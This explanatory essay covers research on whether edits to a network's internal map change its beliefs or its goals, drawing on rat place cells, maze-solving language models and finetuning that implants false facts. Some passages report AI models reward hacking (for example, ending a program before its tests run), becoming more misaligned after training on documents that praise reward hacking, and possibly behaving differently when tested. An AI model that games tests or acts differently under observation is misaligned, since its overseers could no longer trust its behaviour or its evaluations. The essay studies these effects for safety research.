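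Changing what is on the map could also change what the model pursues. In some mazes, the researchers added a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key on 17% of its runs. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, making it falsely believe that a key is nearby might draw it away from the goal in its instructions.

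### Moves that don't follow from the map

Some of the same researchers then tested whether the model's moves make sense given what it represents (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*). They used probes to estimate the probability the model assigned to each possible state of the maze, and inferred from its moves how much it values each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under these beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

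For example, suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the player is at A and a 30% chance of B. Moving up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving left is worth 0 from A and 2 from B. The expected values are 0.7 for up and 0.6 for left, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.1.

Over 3,194 moves, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterward, so its moves became more consistent with its decoded beliefs. But those beliefs became less precise about the player's location. The probe's best guess was within one step of the player 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterward. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values did not predict the model's moves very well. With four moves to choose from, they predicted 29.2% correctly before reasoning and 45.2% afterward.

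The researchers also tried to change the model's move by editing its activity over about the last 12 tokens (short pieces of text) of its reasoning. A probe could predict fairly well from this activity how strongly the model favored one move over the others. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activity over these tokens with activity from a different decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time at the best layer.

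Changing the text of the reasoning worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the model's choice when it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it was going to make. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence worked 62.5% of the time.

The probe read how decided the model was, and the edits targeted which move it chose. Okcu and colleagues weren't trying to rewrite the model's map, so these failed edits don't show that rewriting it is impossible. They also point out that the model may still use the information in this activity, and that their edits may have been the wrong way to change it.

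### Why reading is easier than rewriting

A probe needs to find only one copy of a piece of information, but an edit has to change every copy the network relies on. Reading and editing may also require different population dimensions, as in the two-cell example.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for when a network has a "world model". A simple function should be able to recover the state of the world from the network's activity. For the network to have learned the model, the same kind of function should not be able to recover that state directly from the input. Experimenters can then use edits to test whether the network uses the model. The Sokoban plans do well by these criteria, since probes given only the board did much worse than probes given the network's activity, and the edits changed what the network did. The language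 model's map does less well, because the prompt already contains a symbol for every square.

Some information in a network's state can be both read and edited. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a network to predict how two colliding objects move. Some training examples showed what would happen if one object's velocity suddenly changed. The researchers could give an object a new velocity with a single edit along only four directions of the network's 192-dimensional state. The network then predicted the new motion for 12 steps without further intervention. But an edit to an object's position failed the researchers' specificity tests.

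Liu and Chen's network makes predictions but has no goals for an edit to change. If engineers built an agent that used a separate network like this to predict the world, its beliefs would be easier to edit without changing its goals. But if the agent had several goals, a changed prediction could still affect which one it pursued, as happened in the maze.

### Implanting facts by finetuning

Engineers can also change a language model's beliefs by changing its weights. In synthetic document finetuning, they generate thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true and train the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 documents for each claim. One claim was that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

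To see how deeply a model believed a claim, the researchers tested whether it used the claim in related tasks, stuck to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements. Finetuned models often passed these tests. Many kept their false beliefs even when a prompt warned them they had just learned something false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, held up less well. When a claim was only stated in the prompt, models gave it up under challenge, and a method that directly edits the weights for individual facts did poorly overall.

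These tests measure how well a belief has taken hold, but not whether the model's values have changed. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only factual beliefs, not normative ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines side effects on neighboring beliefs rather than values, such as whether learning about a new planet makes a model expect new astronomy textbooks. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that an implanted belief about oversight changed a model's behavior where the belief was relevant but not in a plain condition, as we would expect if only the belief had changed.

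Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did check for broader changes. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before it reaches the tests. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A training prompt that presents reward hacking as acceptable can prevent this spread, and Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief could too.

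Researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after further training on coding problems where it could cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models. Even before the coding training, the documents had made the model do worse on one of the three misalignment tests. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor predictor of how later training would change it.

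A second experiment used about 19,000 documents stating that reward hackers favor consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their outcomes. The model became much more consequentialist only when it was trained on these documents and then learned to reward hack. An implanted belief can therefore have little effect on a model's apparent values at first and then change them during later training.

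Other studies also find that training a model on documents about AI systems can affect its behavior. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that documents discussing the tendency of Anthropic's Claude to reward hack could make a model reward hack more or less often, even though the documents contained no examples of it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training learned different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications of how they should behave.

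We might expect a false belief about cakes to affect a model's values less than one about AI systems, because the model can apply claims about AI systems to itself. But this doesn't settle whether ordinary facts are safe to implant. The experiments that found changes in values used documents about how AI systems behave or should behave, while the tests of ordinary facts mostly measured how strongly models believed them.

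## How to tell a changed belief from a changed goal

The experiments on place cells seem to support a general argument that any edit to a trained network's map will also change its goal. The argument has three premises:

- Training on reward shapes a system's internal map.
- Whatever reward shapes carries information about the goal.
- Editing something that carries information about the goal changes the goal.

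If all of this is true, nobody can change a reward-trained network's beliefs about the world and leave its goals alone.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The premise that reward shapes the map has good support, because place fields gather near rewards in many experiments, though not in Pfeiffer's or Duvelle's. The premise is true almost by definition for the maze network, because reward drove its training. But a language model learns much of what it represents by predicting text, so reward may have had little effect on its map of a grid.

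Reward can shape a map without giving it information about the goal, contrary to the next premise. For example, reward teaches a maze network to detect walls, since a network that kept running into them would rarely reach the cheese. But activity in a wall detector shows where the walls are, not what the network is looking for. Reward also shapes the map in Kumar's model, but that map doesn't encode reward. Some cells do carry information about the goal, such as those behind Golipour's goal axis, but it took a measurement to establish that.

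The argument also uses "goal" to mean both a location and what the animal ultimately wants. Reward-relative cells carry information about the goal location, so editing them might send a thirsty mouse to the wrong part of the track, but it would still be looking for water. Changing where the agent looks may be the whole purpose of the edit, so the argument's conclusion is harmless if it concerns only locations. There is much less evidence for the argument if it concerns ultimate goals, because no experiment has clearly shown that place cells represent how much an animal wants a reward.

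Editing something that carries goal information doesn't always change the goal either. The edit may leave that information intact, as adding 2 to both cells did in the two-cell example. Or it may change the information without changing what the agent does, because the agent relies on another copy. Golipour's rats still went to the correct well after the researchers weakened the goal signal in CA1.

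The argument therefore doesn't prove its conclusion, but the conclusion can still be true of a particular edit, so we have to test each edit separately. An edit can change what a network pursues without changing any information about goals. Giving Mini's network a false location for the cheese may have done this.

### An example with water and sugar

Suppose an agent expects water on the left with probability 0.8 and sugar on the right with probability 0.5. Each is worth 1 to the agent. It multiplies probability by worth, gets 0.8 for the left and 0.5 for the right, and goes left. Then someone edits the agent's map, and the agent goes right instead.

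The edit may have lowered the probability of water on the left to 0.4, or it may have lowered the value of water to 0.5, which makes the left option worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both give the left option the same value, so the agent will make the same choice between left and right however often we repeat the test.

To tell a changed belief from a changed goal, we can offer water at a third place, where the agent still expects it with probability 0.8 after the edit. If only the belief about the left changed, the third place is worth 0.8 and the agent prefers it to the sugar. If water is now worth half as much to the agent, the third place is worth 0.4 and the agent takes the sugar.

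This test can give the wrong result if the edit acted on the sugar. An agent that now expects sugar on the right with probability 0.9 would also choose sugar over water at the third place, although only a belief has changed. We can avoid this error by moving the sugar to an unedited fourth place, where the agent expects it with the original probability of 0.5.

| What the edit changed | Water left or sugar right | Water at third place or sugar right | Water at third place or sugar at fourth place |
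|---|---|---|---|
| Water on the left is less likely (0.4) | 0.4 or 0.5: sugar | 0.8 or 0.5: water | 0.8 or 0.5: water |
| Water is worth less (0.5) | 0.4 or 0.5: sugar | 0.4 or 0.5: sugar | 0.4 or 0.5: sugar |
| Sugar on the right is more likely (0.9) | 0.8 or 0.9: sugar | 0.8 or 0.9: sugar | 0.8 or 0.5: water |
| Sugar is worth more (1.8) | 0.8 or 0.9: sugar | 0.8 or 0.9: sugar | 0.8 or 0.9: sugar |

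When offered a choice between two new places, one with water and one with sugar, the agent chooses water if the edit changed its belief about an old place, and sugar if the edit changed how much it values either reward.

Some edits would still mislead us. If the agent now expects water half as often everywhere, it will choose sugar at the new places, and a changed belief will look like a changed goal. With a rat, we could put water directly in its mouth and see how eagerly it drinks, since this doesn't depend on what it expects to find. We could make the opposite mistake if the agent has come to dislike the left side itself. It would choose water at the third place, as though only its belief about where water is had changed. To check, we could show it that there is water on the left. If it still stays away, it has some other reason to avoid the place.

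Real agents also don't always choose the better option. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists and machine-learning researchers have arrived at the same formula for this, called softmax. For options worth a and b, the probability of choosing the first is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

An agent that follows this formula would choose the water at the third place 57.4% of the time if its belief had changed (0.8 versus 0.5) and 47.5% of the time if its value had changed (0.4 versus 0.5). We would need hundreds of choices to tell these rates apart, and an animal would learn about the new places while making those choices.

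### What behavior alone can't settle

The test also assumes that the agent picks the option with the higher expected value. If the edit made the agent pick the lower one instead, it would go right, because 0.5 is less than 0.8, and it would choose sugar at the new places for the same reason. These choices would look exactly like a change in value, although the agent's beliefs and values would be intact.

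Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They divide an agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, since we can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy.

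Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to tell a changed belief from a changed goal, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the policy itself. The agent might want nothing and follow the policy anyway, or it might want only to do whatever the policy does next. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that takes hardly any longer to describe. An agent that likes water and plans well behaves just like one that hates water and always picks what it hates most.

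Armstrong and Mindermann are less conclusive about whether the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of information and that people disagree about which choices are biased. But a complicated policy needs a long description anyway, and the sensible explanation might be the shortest. Even then, simplicity would favor it only slightly over its mirror image.

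They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning, which observation can't provide. For an edit, it may be enough to assume that the agent plans the same way before and after. We can check this in part by offering water with probability 0.8 at one new place and 0.3 at another. An agent that values water less will still choose the first place, while one with a reversed planner will choose the second. This test could miss more complicated changes to the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far an agent can depart from the standard models of behavior before we infer the wrong reward.

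A language model's choices can also change when neither its beliefs nor its values have. In three cases, the model that Okcu and colleagues studied correctly reported that a wall was in the way and then chose to move into it. In the decisions for which the researchers also asked about its beliefs, its preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned. At least one of its reports about the current state switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those changes.

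Some uncertainty remains even if we assume the agent plans perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what we can predict about an agent's behavior in a new environment if it always maximizes its expected gain, has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in training, and pursues something we can measure.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Forty percent of the patients it saw in training had a certain blood pressure, and the new patients all take a drug that sets theirs to that level. The training data don't show how well the treatments would work if every patient had that blood pressure. In one model of the world that fits these data perfectly, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another that fits equally well, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for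 80%. The system could hold either model, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The data limit the advantage that the system sees in treatment 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the system pursues something closely related to the patients' health, rather than their health itself, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82 under one set of assumptions. Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range. But if the system learns that something has changed and we don't know how it interprets the change, we can't rule out any decision.

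An edit to a network's map may present a similar problem. If a slightly different maze would have produced the same activity as the edit, we can run the network in that maze and see what it does. But we may learn very little from the network's earlier behavior if the edit produces activity unlike anything it normally has.

### What interventions add

An experimenter can learn more about an animal's goal by changing its environment than by only watching it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a single observed policy can be optimal for many different rewards, including one that is the same for every action. But if the experimenter rearranges the maze, some of these rewards will imply different behavior, as they did when we moved the water to a third place.

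Some ambiguity remains, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. An edit that halved the value of both water and sugar would leave the agent's choice between them unchanged. We could detect the edit by adding an option whose value it probably didn't affect, such as resting. If the effort of running cancels out 0.5 of the reward, for instance, a rat should run for water worth 0.8 but rest when the water is worth only 0.4.

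Arghal and colleagues accept that experiments like these could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees its whole environment, maximizes reward and generalizes perfectly to new environments. They doubt that language models meet these conditions.

If an experimenter can choose the agent's goals, behavior can also reveal its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve long enough sequences of goals, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment. The model can be recovered from the agent's behavior, and the recovered model is more accurate when the sequences are longer or the agent fails less often. We could recover the model before and after an edit, using the same goals each time, and check that only the intended belief changed. This would work less well if the edit also made the agent worse at reaching its goals.

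Interventions inside a network can show whether an edit created a belief or just pushed the network toward an output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a language model to follow a series of moves among eight states and write down the state after each one. Part of each state depended on the order of the moves, and the researchers changed the model's internal record of that part without changing the written text.

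The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Its answer also changed when the next move changed, which would not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model toward one answer. A belief about where water is should pass the same kind of test. If the experimenter blocks the direct path, an agent with a false belief should take a detour to the false location, while an agent that the edit merely pushed to the right should keep turning right.

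### Checking an edit for changes to the goal

Any large disturbance can change what an agent does, so researchers compare an edit with sham edits of the same size, and the result can depend on which shams they choose. Shih and colleagues tested a common way of steering language models, which averages the model's activity over many examples of a task and adds the result to its activity on other prompts. In a Llama model, vectors of the same size in other directions had little effect. In a Qwen model, a random vector had only a weak effect, but three vectors with some meaningful structure worked at least as well as the intended one. Testing only the random vector would have suggested that the intended one was specific to its task.

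Edits can also be much larger than any change the network would make by itself. The steering vectors were 77 times the size of the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At the natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. For a map of rewards, the natural size is how much the activity changes when the reward really moves.

A more demanding sham would move something on the map unrelated to reward, such as a landmark in an unused corner. If the agent then changes its choice between water and sugar at the new places, the editing method affects more than the intended belief. But an edit that is harmless in the corner may still cause problems at the reward. On Sosa's track, most fields near the reward belonged to different cells from those at the ends.

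Making the outcome less desirable tests whether the agent is still pursuing it. Robinson's mice licked too early when the laser activated their reward-zone cells. If a mouse had drunk its fill first, a false belief about its position would give it little reason to lick, but a laser that triggered licking directly might make it lick anyway. If the full mouse didn't lick, the laser could still be a direct trigger that works only in thirsty animals. The test can also miss partial changes in the goal, since a mouse that wants water half as much as before will also stop licking once it is full.

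Researchers can also decode the goal signal before and after the edit. The decoder has to be built from normal activity, so its output may be meaningless if the edited activity is very unusual. Researchers also need to know what the signal represents. If it represents where the water is, as Golipour's goal axis may, then a successful edit to the belief about the water's location should change the signal. Timing also matters, because the preferred move of Okcu's model typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. An edit to the map after that point might seem harmless only because it came too late.

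Another option is to remove the goal dimension from the edit in advance. Suppose our edit adds 2 to cell 1 in the two-cell example, which we can write as e = (2, 0). The goal signal is the difference between the cells, so its direction is d = (1, −1). We remove the part of the edit that lies along this direction:

e − (e·d / d·d) × d = (2, 0) − (2/2) × (1, −1) = (1, 1)

The original edit moved the position from 3 to 3.5 and the difference between the cells from 2 to 4. The new edit also moves the position to 3.5 but leaves the difference at 2.

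This protects only the goal information we have found, and only at the moment of the edit. When Liu and Chen changed four dimensions of their network's state, the effect spread to the rest of the state within a step, so an edit that avoids the goal signal at first may reach it soon afterward. Removing the goal dimension from the edit also can't help if the agent uses its map to decide which goal to pursue, as the maze network seems to. And if the goal dimension represents the location of the water, removing it would cancel an edit meant to change where the agent believes the water is.

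### Where rats and networks differ

Experimenters can control the bodily signals that make a rat thirsty, so they can change how much it wants water while leaving its beliefs about the maze mostly alone. The maze network has no equivalent of thirst. It received rewards only during training, and whatever it pursues now depends on the same weights that produce its map. Even if edits to place cells never affected a rat's thirst, edits to the network's map might still change its goals. We can give a language model a new goal as an instruction, but the instruction is part of the same text as the description of the maze, and the model may represent the two in overlapping ways.

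The comparison can also make edits to networks seem riskier than they are. Researchers can edit a network far more precisely than Robinson's laser could stimulate a mouse's cells. They can also run the same network from the same starting state with and without the edit, and read the probability of each choice directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of trials. The water-and-sugar test is therefore much easier to run on a network than on a rat.

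A capable network might behave differently because it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals could still behave as its developers want when doing so serves those goals. Unlike a rat, a language model might choose water at the third place because it has worked out what the experimenter hopes to see.

A network's mistakes can also look like the pursuit of a goal. When Arghal's maze contained a key but no door, 75% of the model's nonoptimal moves took it toward the key. The model may have valued the key, or it may have lost track of the fact that there was no door. To find out, we could tell the model just before each move that the maze has no door. If it understood this and still moved toward the key, a false belief about a door would not explain its choice.
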